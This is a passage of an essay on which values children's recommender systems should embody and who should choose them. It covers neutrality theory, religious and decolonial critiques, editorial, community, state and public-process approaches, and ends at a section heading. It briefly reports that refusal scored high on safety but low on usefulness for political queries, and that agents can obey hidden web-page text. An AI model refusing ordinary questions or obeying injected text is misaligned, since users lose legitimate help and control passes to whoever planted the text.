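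Philosophers developed the argument for neutrality with governments in mind. According to Richard Arneson's critical essay *Liberal neutrality on the good*, its defenders see it as an extension of religious tolerance. They argue that a state that no longer takes sides between churches should not take sides between other views of the good life either. Charles Larmore bases the argument on respect. Because people can think and act on reasons, whoever sets the rules owes them a justification they could also accept, and that justification cannot rely on contested beliefs about the good life. A person can agree with this without thinking all ways of life are equally good. She can be certain that her neighbour's religion is false and still object to laws that assume it is.

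The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the main reply, which is that people can revise their beliefs, so a government could promote a better way of life and still respect its citizens as reasoners if it told them its reasons. Martha Nussbaum answers that beliefs about the meaning of life matter so deeply to people that official disapproval of them suggests those people are worth less than other citizens. Whichever view is right about governments, the reply doesn't fit a recommender well, because a feed ranks one story above another without giving the child any reasons.

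Companies less clearly have a duty to be neutral than governments do. Patten writes in *Liberal Neutrality* that governments have a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals, and a company falls somewhere between the two. Phillips-Brown thinks market power matters. If forty search engines each had less than 3 per cent of the market, any of them could fairly favour its own products as long as it told its users. Google cannot, because it dominates the market. By the same reasoning, a small Catholic streaming service can openly prefer Catholic stories, while a service that most families in a country depend on should show more restraint.

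American law has so far given platforms considerable freedom here. According to JOLT Digest, an online law publication at Harvard, the US Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* treated feeds that apply a platform's content standards as expressing the platform's views. The Court did not rule on algorithms that only give users what they appear to want, the kind that defenders of neutrality have in mind.

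### Why choice alone cannot rank a catalogue

Phillips-Brown argues that a neutral search engine cannot exist. He counts a search engine as neutral only if relevance alone affects its rankings, but relevance has several dimensions. Suppose a child searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and another briefly describes Hurricane Katrina, which more people have heard of. The first is more informative and the second more salient. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each quality should count, so the designers have to use some other value to decide.

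The searcher's purpose sometimes settles the matter, but a child who is curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to do so. A recommender usually has no precise purpose to guide it either, because it has no query to go on.

Picking at random is not neutral either, because the odds depend on how the options are grouped. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the six, a Democrat has a one in three chance of appearing. If it draws lots between the parties first, the chance is one in two. An app with 90 secular stories and ten religious ones would show a religious story a tenth of the time if it picked randomly among all the stories, and half the time if it first picked randomly between the two kinds.

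Phillips-Brown notes limits to this argument. Values other than relevance have to break ties, but they need not push a clearly less relevant page above a more relevant one. A company can also keep one kind of value, such as political values, out of its ranking. Even then, some groups may have grounds for complaint. If a search engine gives a lot of weight to salience, a little-known party will rank low even though nobody at the company wished it harm. The party can fairly object that the company could have chosen other weights, and so can a small religious community whose stories few people have heard.

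### Aim, effect and justification

The little-known party's complaint is about effects, and the company's defence is about aims. Patten separates these two senses of neutrality from a third, which concerns reasons. He writes about states, but the definitions carry over to a company's rules:

- Neutrality of aim: nobody adopts the rule in order to make one outlook more or less successful.
- Neutrality of effect: the rule does not make any outlook more or less successful than its rivals, measured against some baseline.
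- Neutrality of justification: the reasons for the rule do not depend on judging one outlook better than another. Larmore's stricter version also requires reasons that everyone affected could accept.

Consider a children's catalogue that could include stories about a child with two mothers. Some families have two mothers, and others teach that such marriages are wrong. The app might decide in any of these ways:

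| Decision and reason | Aim | Effect | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the stories and rank them like all others, because people watch them | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Promote them to make such families more accepted, so that children face less bullying | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Promote them because such families are as good as any other | Not neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
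| Omit them because complaints cost the company subscribers | Neutral | Not neutral | Disputed |

The second decision passes one test and fails another because almost every parent, whatever they think of marriage, wants less bullying. The fourth resembles a case of Patten's in which a government establishes the majority's religion only to strengthen the state's authority. The government does not judge whether the religion is true, yet most people would say that it had taken sides. An app that drops the stories to avoid complaints likewise judges nobody, but it lets the judgements of those who complain determine what it shows. Its decision meets Patten's definition of neutral justification but probably fails Larmore's, since a family with two mothers has little reason to accept it.

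No decision in the table is neutral in effect, and it is hard to think of one that would be. Including the stories makes it somewhat harder for some parents to pass on their view of marriage, and omitting them makes life somewhat harder for children whose families never appear. Patten points out that even basic freedoms are not neutral in effect, because unpopular ways of life lose members when people are free to leave. He concludes that liberals cannot believe in a general duty to be neutral in effect.

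A Maryland school board faced a similar choice when it found that its English books had no LGBTQ characters. It added five storybooks for young children and at first let parents withdraw their children from the lessons that used them, but later stopped. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025), six of the nine justices sided with parents who wanted the option back. Justice Samuel Alito called the books "unmistakably normative" because they presented some values as things to celebrate and others as things to reject. He also noted that the people choosing the books had to ask whether each one reinforced or disrupted "heteronormativity", which is evidence about the board's aim. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said the books exposed pupils to the message that LGBTQ people exist. The board's stated reason was that all children should find families like theirs in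 what they read, which people could accept without agreeing about marriage. The board may therefore have had a neutral justification for the books but not a neutral aim. The ruling concerned lessons that children had to attend, so it does not bind a video app.

Patten proposes another standard, neutrality of treatment, which a policy meets if it gives rival outlooks equal help. A council that opens a field to any team treats softball and cricket players equally, even if too few people want to play cricket for there to be a game. A council that builds a skateboard park can treat people equally by also building pools and squash courts. A children's app could apply the same upload rules, labels and filters to every outlook, and license a series on the prophets as well as one about a child with two mothers. A company can check whether it has done this without predicting what children will come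 to believe, so the standard is more practical than neutrality of effect. Neutrality of treatment works less well for the default, where one story has to come first.

Perhaps a system can at least be neutral to some degree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz and proposes eight ways for language models to approximate neutrality on political questions. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Each has drawbacks. According to the summary in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), refusal scored 100 per cent for safety but poorly for usefulness in a test of nine models on 7,314 political queries. Presenting every reasonable view is fairer but can overwhelm people, and somebody must decide which views are reasonable. A recommender can use labels and present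 a range of views, but it cannot really refuse, because it has to show users something.

### Four answers to moral disagreement

If a company cannot avoid favouring some outlooks, it needs a way to think about the disagreement between them. Relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or false only by the standards of a particular culture or person. The American Anthropological Association took a similar view in a 1947 statement to the United Nations, arguing that cultures deserve respect because nobody had found a scientific way to rank them.

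A moral question can have an answer even if people disagree about it or cannot yet settle it. Astronomers disagreed about whether the Earth moves long before they could prove that it does. Many moral disagreements are also partly factual. For example, two parents who both want to protect their children may disagree about whether ghost stories are harmful. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a stronger argument against objective moral truth. He argued that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than live monogamously because they approve of it. If moral codes in general grow out of ways of life, that is some evidence that they do not reflect an independent truth. But Mackie concluded that moral claims are false, not that each is true for its own culture, so his argument does not directly support relativism.

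Relativism doesn't support the rule "respect every culture" either. Bernard Williams pointed out that if "right" only means "right for a given society", nobody can then say that it is right for all societies to leave one another alone. The rule is itself a moral claim, and some cultures reject it, including those that think it a duty to correct religious error. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that aligning AI with "universal values" must above all mean recognising particular ones, which is itself a demand on everybody. One can defend that demand, but only with moral reasons. Relativism also gives an app little practical guidance, since it doesn't settle whose standards apply in a home with a devout grandmother and secular parents.

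Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, distinguished it from relativism, which he compared to one person liking coffee and another liking champagne, with nothing more to be said. He thought values differ from such tastes because people can understand why someone in another culture lives for honour or for mercy, and can see that both are worth something, even though no life can have all of both. On this view, a folk tale about obeying one's elders and a cartoon about thinking for oneself can both express something good, and there may be no correct answer about which should come first.

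Pluralists therefore have reason to distrust averages. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. If half of all families treasure a story and the other half forbid it, the average of their views is indifference, which none of them feels. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. Some believers object to averaging for another reason. In *AI Gets Religion. (And It Doesn’t Get Religion at All.)* (2026), written for the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, Parker compares the approach to mixing several colours of Play-Doh. He objects because he believes that one faith is true, so he would also have to reject Berlin's pluralism.

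A third answer takes no position on what makes a good life and treats universal human rights as a minimum. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, notes that rights against violence and interference have wide support but leave most choices open, while rights to particular goods and services give more guidance but have less support. A human rights standard would keep incitement to violence out of a children's catalogue, but it would not help the app choose between the cartoon and the folk tale. Both sides of the disagreement over the story with two mothers can appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes both a prior right for parents to choose their children's education and a right to protection against discrimination.

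The last answer comes from John Rawls, who thought that people with different religions and philosophies could agree on principles for a shared institution, each for their own reasons. A Muslim might support freedom of worship because the Quran forbids compulsion in religion, and an atheist because she values autonomy. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi apply it to AI in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) and suggest principles that people across the world could endorse. They add that such a consensus is valuable only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion. Gabriel's later work puts more weight on procedure. According to an abstract on Oxford Talks, he now holds that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, because its makers need to justify how it operates to the people it affects.

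Parents with very different beliefs could probably agree on many rules for a children's app, such as honest labels, working filters and no advertising disguised as stories. They are much less likely to agree on what the app should show first. An overlapping consensus can therefore justify many of the rules around a ranking, but it may do little to justify the ranking itself.

### Is a secular default neutral ground?

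Many religious parents would say that a recommender's usual default is already a moral education. Inglese (2026) argues this in the *Catholic Herald* article *How Netflix is reshaping children's moral imagination*, drawing on the Christian idea of the family as a "domestic church" that shapes a child's loves and sense of the good. On this view, stories that present same-sex parents as ordinary teach children something about marriage before they can judge it, and so do not give them "neutral ground". In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) draws on Pope Francis to argue that recommenders shape people's preferences as well as reflecting them.

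Inglese's main statistic is weak. She cites a study by Concerned Women for America, a conservative advocacy group, which found LGBT-themed or sexualised content in over 41 per cent of Netflix's G-rated children's shows. She calls this over-representation, because only 7 to 10 per cent of people identify as LGBT. But a share of shows is not comparable to a share of people. If 7 per cent of characters were LGBT and writers spread them at random, about 44 per cent of shows with eight characters would include at least one. The group also counted characters it thought were only implied to be gay. But Inglese's main argument does not depend on the statistic, since a single story can teach a child something.

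A liberal who follows Patten can agree that the default is not neutral, because Patten himself bases neutrality on a value, that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. This is coherent, because people are often neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. In his example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Patten does not extend neutrality to outlooks that would deny others the same fair opportunity.

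The liberal can add that leaving the stories out also teaches children something, and that a Catholic default would shape Muslim children just as a secular one shapes Catholic children. Families can fairly ask for equal means to find, avoid and understand what platforms offer. The liberal therefore has good reason to accept Inglese's complaint that platforms rarely tell parents about such themes.

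The reply is weaker for young children. "Formation precedes freedom," Inglese writes, and a fair opportunity to live by one's convictions means little to a child who does not have any yet. Someone has to shape the child first, and neutrality between adults' outlooks does not determine who. The objection therefore succeeds against any company that calls its default neutral, but it does not show that the default should be religious.

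### Are universal values Western?

Decolonial writers make a similar criticism, many of them building on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that the cultural hierarchies of colonial rule outlasted the empires. A platform that follows this pattern treats individual choice and self-expression as universal human desires, and deference to elders as a local custom. It builds choice and self-expression into its defaults and, at best, offers deference to elders as an optional setting.

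Even a company that consults every religion can make this mistake. The anthropologist Webb Keane told ABC News that people who look for moral principles in religion tend to think of it as a rule book. That picture fits scriptural religions, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts those in which ritual and relationships matter more than doctrine. Even within a scriptural religion, much of what matters may not fit it. Knowing how to divide the horse meat at a Kyrgyz funeral dinner, for example, is a practice that a list of values would probably record only as "tradition".

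Universalists reply that where an idea came from does not determine whether it is right or who may use it. They also dispute the history. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the main drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and independence movements used the language of rights against European empires. When the United Nations voted on the declaration in 1948, Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because it objected to the freedom to change one's religion. Pakistan's delegate, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that freedom by citing the Quran, so Muslims disagreed on this point. The decolonial argument also depends on at least one universal value, that it is wrong anywhere for one people to dominate another.

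Many decolonial writers would accept that last point, because their complaint is about who gets to say what is universal. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. AI ethics has a similar problem. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of guidelines in 2019 and found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. These words often meant different things in different guidelines, and few of the documents came from Africa, South America or Central Asia. The agreement may be real, but it is mostly among people in rich countries, and it cannot show what parents in Kyrgyzstan would endorse.

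## Who should choose the values: the company, the user, the community or the public?

No ranking is neutral in its effects, so somebody has to choose the values behind it, and many people could claim a say. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by their place in the system. Consumers receive the recommendations, and providers supply the items. "Upstream" stakeholders contribute to what the providers supply, as a songwriter does for a singer. "Downstream" stakeholders are affected by the consumers' choices. When software recommends children's books to teachers, for example, the teachers are the consumers, and the children and their parents are downstream. The company that runs the system has its own goals, and third parties such as regulators may set limits.

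Burke and colleagues call for multistakeholder evaluation, which means assessing the quality of recommendations for several of these groups. Such an evaluation might show that a book service saves teachers time but leaves parents unhappy. But it would not give the parents any power over the service, and the operator could ignore the results. Someone still has to decide whose judgement prevails when the groups disagree.

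### The company and its editors

A company already chooses values whenever it sets weights or defaults, so one answer is to let it choose them openly and hold it responsible for the results. It knows its catalogue, it can correct a mistake quickly, and parents know where to complain. The argument is strongest for an organisation with a public mission and staff trained to apply it.

The Royal Charter of the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, obliges it to inform, educate and entertain, to be impartial, and to represent the diverse communities of the United Kingdom. The BBC also controls its catalogue, so its software mostly chooses among programmes and articles that editors have already approved. But the software can make good programmes hard to find or show children something meant for adults, and the BBC's data scientists knew of no metric for how well a list of recommendations served the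 Charter's purposes.

By 2023 they had brought editors into the development process instead. The data scientists first compare algorithms and explain the trade-offs, such as higher accuracy for a narrower range of programmes, and choose one with editors and product managers. Editors then assemble a set of awkward items, including political, legal and distressing ones, and run it through a prototype. They score and comment on the resulting recommendations in an internal web tool. The data scientists turn those comments into rules that block certain kinds of item or move them up or down the list. The cycle repeats until the scores pass a threshold, and the system has to stay above a threshold for several weeks before the public sees it.

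One team reduced popularity bias in a recommender with inverse propensity scoring, which gives a click more weight if the system rarely showed the item. In the simplest version, if an app shows a cartoon to 80 per cent of children and a folk tale to 10 per cent, a click on the tale counts eight times as much as a click on the cartoon.

The BBC still measured a live recommender's success by how often people clicked. The editors' rules therefore limited what an engagement-driven system could do but did not give it a different goal. The BBC also had no way to tell users why they were seeing a particular recommendation.

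One objection is that viewers did not choose the editors, who may know little about a Pentecostal or a Somali family's idea of a good children's story. The BBC can reply that its editors work under a published charter and an outside regulator, and that the households who pay for the service can hold them to it. A commercial platform cannot give that answer. Burke and colleagues found that Spotify admits, at the bottom of a help page, that "the cost of content or whether we can monetize it" may influence recommendations, and they call even this much openness rare. The BBC's method also depends on a catalogue small enough for editors to know, and YouTube's is too large. The method is a good model for a national broadcaster's children's app, but it gives little support to letting a global video platform choose the values.

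### A feed or an agent of one's own

If each person could choose their own ranking, families would not need to agree with one another or with an editor. Bluesky, a social network whose published technical rules let outsiders add to it, comes close to offering this choice. Anyone can create a custom feed and decide which posts qualify and how to rank them. When a user opens the feed, the app gets a list of posts from the creator's server, then fetches those posts and displays them in that order. A teacher in Bishkek could run a feed of Kyrgyz stories without persuading the company that Kyrgyz matters, although she could only draw on what people had posted.

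Outside services that rank a platform's content are called middleware, and few exist beyond Bluesky. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a lack of data. Conventional recommenders depend on records of users' behaviour, which the big platforms refuse to share, citing commercial advantage and data-protection law.

Lazar and colleagues propose to do without those records by having a language model read the stories and ask the family what it wants. Their recommender has four parts:

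- a written statement of the user's preferences and any wider social values, which the user can inspect and correct
- a record of what the user has seen lately, so that the feed does not become repetitive
- a way of finding candidates, which may include browsing many different sites
- a model that ranks the candidates using the other three

Parents could tell such an agent that they want stories in Kyrgyz, nothing that mocks religion, and an occasional surprise. Lazar and colleagues suggest that it could treat some preferences as near-absolute constraints and others as softer, which would suit families who want a prohibition enforced. They also expect it to serve people's considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with good information, a wide range of options and enough self-control. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "attention guardians". He expects the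 major platforms to block them, and thinks they could be most useful for social media built on open protocols.

All this requires a lot of effort from users, and Lazar and colleagues admit that people like feeds that require none. They say there is no easy solution beyond careful interface design. Most people leave recommender controls alone, so many would keep the defaults set by the agent's maker. Judging by the advice current models give, those defaults may be more individualist than the family using the agent. The parents might then mistake the maker's values for a neutral reading of their own, and the mistake could be harder to notice if the agent talks fluently about their faith.

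Ownership matters for the same reason. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that agents run by the dominant internet companies would deepen surveillance and make those companies' services harder to leave. It calls for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, along with common standards that let agents work across services. Even an agent that works for the family can mistake hidden text on a web page for an instruction. Lazar and colleagues accept that no current model is immune to this, but consider the threat "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That judgement is doubtful for an agent that holds a detailed written account of a child's beliefs and fears.

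Personal agents might also divide people further. Lazar and colleagues reply that people can already shut themselves in a bubble and mostly do not, and that users can tell an agent to seek variety. But avoiding other people's views takes effort today, and an agent would do it after a single instruction, so behaviour on current platforms is only a rough guide to how people would use agents. Lazar and colleagues also say little about how a group could keep anything in common if everyone's agent worked well.

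### What people lose when every feed is personal

Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues take up that problem in *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023). They borrow an idea from public broadcasting, which has long tried to offer varied programmes that the whole population shares. They quote the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who held that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. A recommender that shows Kyrgyz folk tales only to Kyrgyz speakers may please every user, but it won't introduce the tales to Russian-speaking children who live nearby.

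Their measure, commonality, starts with a category of works that editors want everyone to know, and estimates how familiar each user becomes with it. Suppose the category contains two folk tales, and a child's list reads tale, cartoon, tale. A child who stops after the first or second item has seen half the category, and a child who reaches the third has seen all of it. The probability of stopping at position *k* is (1 − γ)γ^(*k*−1), where γ, the child's patience, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, the probabilities for the three positions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the child's familiarity is

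0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.5.

If the cartoon moves to the top of the list, familiarity falls to 0.25.

The system's commonality for that category is the product of all users' familiarity scores, which represents the probability that every user becomes familiar with the category. Multiplying makes the measure very sensitive to any user with a low score. If one app gives two children scores of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both average 0.5, but commonality is 0.25 for the first app and 0.09 for the second. With thousands of users the product becomes tiny, so the researchers take its logarithm. When there are several categories, they rank the systems on each and add up the ranks.

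The researchers tested the measure on records from about 6,000 film viewers, 19,000 music listeners and 7,000 readers. For films and books, the most accurate recommenders were not usually the ones with the most commonality. Commonality's rank correlation with precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was −0.12 for films and 0.05 for books, but 0.51 for music. Commonality correlated much more closely with two existing measures of novelty (between 0.70 and 0.85), so it is less distinctive than its definition suggests. The researchers then mixed works from the promoted categories into each person's list. Commonality rose and accuracy fell gradually, which suggests that a service could add some shared items without ruining its recommendations.

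The researchers chose the categories themselves, including films by women and books from Africa, and involved no editors in the test. The test also assumed that everyone begins with the same knowledge and sees a single list. Nobody checked whether people felt closer to their neighbours afterwards, and Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside quantity to validate the measure against.

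Because commonality multiplies familiarity scores together, a single religious family that blocks every story about spirits reduces the whole population's score for that category to zero. A company trying to maximise commonality would therefore have a reason to push these stories hardest on the families most determined to refuse them. It is safer to use the measure to describe what a population shares than to treat it as a target, unless the company first excludes anyone who has opted out.

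### The community and its dissenters

Somebody also has to decide which works everyone should know. Ferraro and colleagues give the job to editors who act as "conduits" for what they call a value community. This is a group of people, such as the followers of a musical genre, who share cultural interests and have varying degrees of expertise in them. The editors' authority comes from their link to that community, and their categories should change as its judgements do.

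Communities have a good claim to choose the values, because they have knowledge that neither an engineer nor a single family can supply. Their members can tell which version of a folk tale belongs at a funeral and which is a joke. Communities can also maintain practices that no family can keep up alone, since a child who speaks Kyrgyz needs other children to speak it with. A mosque, a language association or a parents' group could use this knowledge to publish a feed or to label items for other feeds.

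It is hard to decide who speaks for the community. Ferraro and colleagues expect "lively and shifting dissensus" among its members. This does little harm among music fans, who can always start another playlist, but someone who leaves a religious community can lose their marriage prospects or their children's school places.

Israel's "kosher" phones show the benefits and drawbacks of letting a community choose. A rabbinical committee approves the phones for ultra-Orthodox Jews. The phones block the open internet, and the committee decides which numbers they cannot call. A common standard is a relief to parents who want a sheltered home, because their children's friends have the same phones. But the approved phones have traditionally had their own ranges of numbers, so neighbours and schools can tell who uses one. Critics have accused the committee of blocking helplines for victims of abuse.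 In 2022 Yoaz Hendel, then communications minister, moved to let people keep their numbers when they switched to ordinary phones, and rabbinical leaders objected.

The phones filter content rather than rank it, but a community could control a recommender in the same way. That control would be much less dangerous if several bodies could publish feeds in the name of the same faith, so that a liberal mosque and a conservative one each had their own. People should also be able to leave a feed without anyone finding out, and no feed should be able to hide emergency help. Some religious leaders would object that this makes a binding way of life optional. They would be right that it weakens their authority, but the members most at risk from that authority need a way to leave privately.

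### The state

A voluntary feed does little for a language whose speakers are already switching to another. Each family may sensibly choose the bigger language because it has more cartoons and leads to better jobs, but together their choices weaken the smaller language, which few of them wanted. Governments can change the conditions for everyone at once, as they have long done for radio and television. Their rules for online services favour very different things.

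China's regulations explicitly require recommendation services to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the social order. The regulations, issued by the country's internet regulator and three other agencies, have been in force since March 2022. They require companies to put such content in the most visible places, including home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Companies must also let users turn personalised recommendations off, so the regulations give users more control over their data while also increasing the state's control over what they see.

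The European Union has a quota for on-demand video services that is based on where works come from, not on the values they express. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as amended in 2018, requires these services to fill at least 30 per cent of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. A film can count as European whether it praises tradition or ridicules it. Member states may exempt small services. The quota covers services such as Netflix, which choose what they carry, but not video-sharing platforms such as YouTube.

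Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 goes further by regulating the recommendations themselves. *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, under the Act, online streamers "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. In August 2026, the broadcasting regulator said it would keep working out what this requires in practice, after the issue helped end trade talks with the United States.

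The legislature of Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, unanimously passed its own law in December 2025, after the culture minister, Mathieu Lacombe, introduced it by saying that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). Québec Official Publisher's *Bill 109, An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (2025) creates a right to "discoverability" of original French-language works. A work is discoverable if it is available online and easy to find, in particular for "a person not searching for it". Recommenders help people find works they aren't searching for.

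| | What the rule favours | What it asks of services | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Content that fits "mainstream values" | Show it in the most visible places | In force since March 2022 |
| European Union | Works made in Europe | At least 30 per cent of on-demand catalogues, with prominence | Adopted in 2018, applied through national laws |
| Canada | Canadian programmes | Promote and recommend them | Law passed in 2023, detailed rules unfinished in August 2026 |
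| Quebec | French-language works from any country | Quotas and recommendation duties, which the government may set | Passed in December 2025, not in force in late August 2026 |

The Quebec law leaves the most important decisions to the government, which can set by regulation the proportion of French content and the duties on recommendation. It can also let a platform substitute other measures if they work at least as well. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*, notes that in August the province still had to set up an oversight office and write those regulations. Plante (2026), in *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone*, reports that during the autumn election campaign the pro-independence Parti Québécois said it would aim for 30 per cent French content on the large platforms.

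Geist, a law professor who has opposed the law from the start, argues that broadcasting is a federal matter and that a quota will lead services to cut English programmes. His second point is plausible because a service with 10,000 titles, 1,500 of them in French, could reach 30 per cent either by adding about 2,140 French titles or by removing 5,000 titles in other languages. The service would lose little by removing titles that hardly anyone watches, and the first to go might include films in Arabic or Haitian Creole that matter a great deal to a few families. Requiring a fixed number of French titles would avoid this, and the law allows the government to set a quantity instead of a proportion.

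A catalogue quota also does not change how videos are ranked. YouTube had plenty of Kyrgyz cartoons, but its recommendations still moved away from them within a few clicks. The duties on recommendation are therefore the part of the Canadian and Quebec laws that would matter most to children, and also the part that comes closest to a government choosing what a particular child sees next.

Language rules like Quebec's leave families more moral freedom than China's rules on values do. A Quebec service could meet its duties with Catholic stories, secular ones or a dubbed American cartoon, since the government may count French versions as well as original French works. But the law's aim isn't neutral. Its preamble calls Quebec "the most legitimate judge of the state of its language and culture" and says that what young people watch influences their attachment to the Quebec nation. An English-speaking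 or Cree family in Montreal may not want that attachment strengthened. The law exempts platforms that mainly offer Indigenous content, and although this helps Cree broadcasters, it doesn't help a Cree child who watches Netflix.

Quebec's legislature is elected, and courts can review its laws. A Tibetan family in China who reject the official version of "mainstream values" have no comparable way to object. This difference in accountability matters as much as the difference between values and language, because an elected government could also misuse a values rule, but voters could remove that government. Quebec's own accountability is weaker in one respect, since platforms must give the minister data on how French works fare, but the law denies the public access to the documents. The minister has to publish a report only once every three years, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether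 the rules work.

### Asking the public

Elections settle few questions about recommender systems, and a platform with users in a hundred countries has no electorate. A public process instead asks a group of ordinary people to write or choose the principles. Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that voting and discussion can show that people have actively endorsed the principles, which a philosopher's argument cannot do. He thinks this endorsement matters most for technology used on a national or global scale.

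The best-known trial concerned a chatbot. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a small model on them. These principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Ordinary people can therefore write rules that work, at least for a chatbot, but what they wrote was uneven. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) lists among the shared values "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

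A longer process can produce more specific results. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped adapt an AI system that generates images of public spaces such as streets and squares. Participants came up with 634 concepts and condensed them in workshops into six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The project then collected 37,710 judgements about which of two images better met a criterion, and used them to train the system. People preferred the new system's images more often than the original's, but many comparisons were neutral.

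In Mushkani's reading, those neutral verdicts may mean that a person saw no difference between two pictures, or that they thought a square was welcoming to one group and threatening to another. The training method needed a winner for each pair, so the project used majority votes and lost that information. Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for the general problem, in which a system turns a disputed idea into a fixed category that the people affected cannot challenge. For example, the makers of a children's app might ask hundreds of religious parents to score cartoons for "tradition" without ever asking whether a single score for tradition makes sense, so the parents would have no influence over what was measured.

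### Why an inclusive process can lack authority

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to find such gaps. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates two levels of choice. At the first level, designers decide what counts as a value and how to measure it. At the second, somebody decides who has the authority to make those decisions and by what process. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, which presents a fuller version of the framework, names five components: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. The first four belong to the first level and legitimacy to the second. Applied to Anthropic's experiment, they look like this:

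| Component | What somebody has to decide | What the experiment did |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as a value | Asked for statements about how an AI should behave |
| Origin | Whose values count | Recruited about 1,000 American adults |
| Measurement | How to record the values | Let people agree, disagree or pass on each statement |
| Aggregation | How to combine them | Kept statements with support across different groups of voters |
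| Legitimacy | Who may make these four choices, and why | Left them to the organisers |

The experiment included many more people than a company's policy team does. But the participants did not choose the voting method or decide which statements the organisers would discard as duplicates or as technically infeasible. Anthropic then decided which of the results to use. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

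Kasirzadeh calls the worst cases "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to many perspectives hides a system that serves only one. Most designers are probably less cynical. In the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh said that designers seem to pick their methods with "a little bit of randomness" and rarely explain why one approach is more legitimate than another.

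A sceptic could object that this demand never ends, because if the participants must approve the voting method, somebody has to choose a method for that vote too, and so on. Gabriel raises a related difficulty, that a vote cannot by itself settle who should vote or how to count the votes. Kasirzadeh accepts that there is no single correct way to put pluralism into practice, and proposes that developers publish "value cards" stating the choices they have made. This would help outsiders criticise a system, but Mushkani points out that disclosure does not by itself transfer any authority.

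Mushkani's own requirements are more useful here because they do not depend on a perfect first vote. A simplified category is acceptable if its scope is limited, its designers have explained it and recorded the objections, and the people it affects can have it revised or appeal against it. Anyone, even a company, can start this process as long as others can later overrule its decisions. The requirements come from a review of earlier work, 11 interviews and three urban projects, and nobody has yet tested them on a recommender.

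A thousand Americans cannot authorise the values of an app for Kyrgyz children, however carefully somebody counts their votes. A panel of 50 parents in Kyrgyzstan, though far smaller, would have a better claim to decide if it could reject the label "tradition" and make the company replace it. Parents who disagreed with the panel would still need a way to appeal or a different feed to choose.

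## What happens when parents, children and the system disagree?

A family that can choose its own feed still has to agree on what it wants. Parents disagree with each other, with their own parents and with their children, while the software keeps responding to whatever the child last watched. Research on these disputes is thin. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*, reviewed 53 studies of language models in family education and found little evidence on how families negotiate authority and rules. Two studies from autumn 2026 did ask family members what they want.

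### What families report

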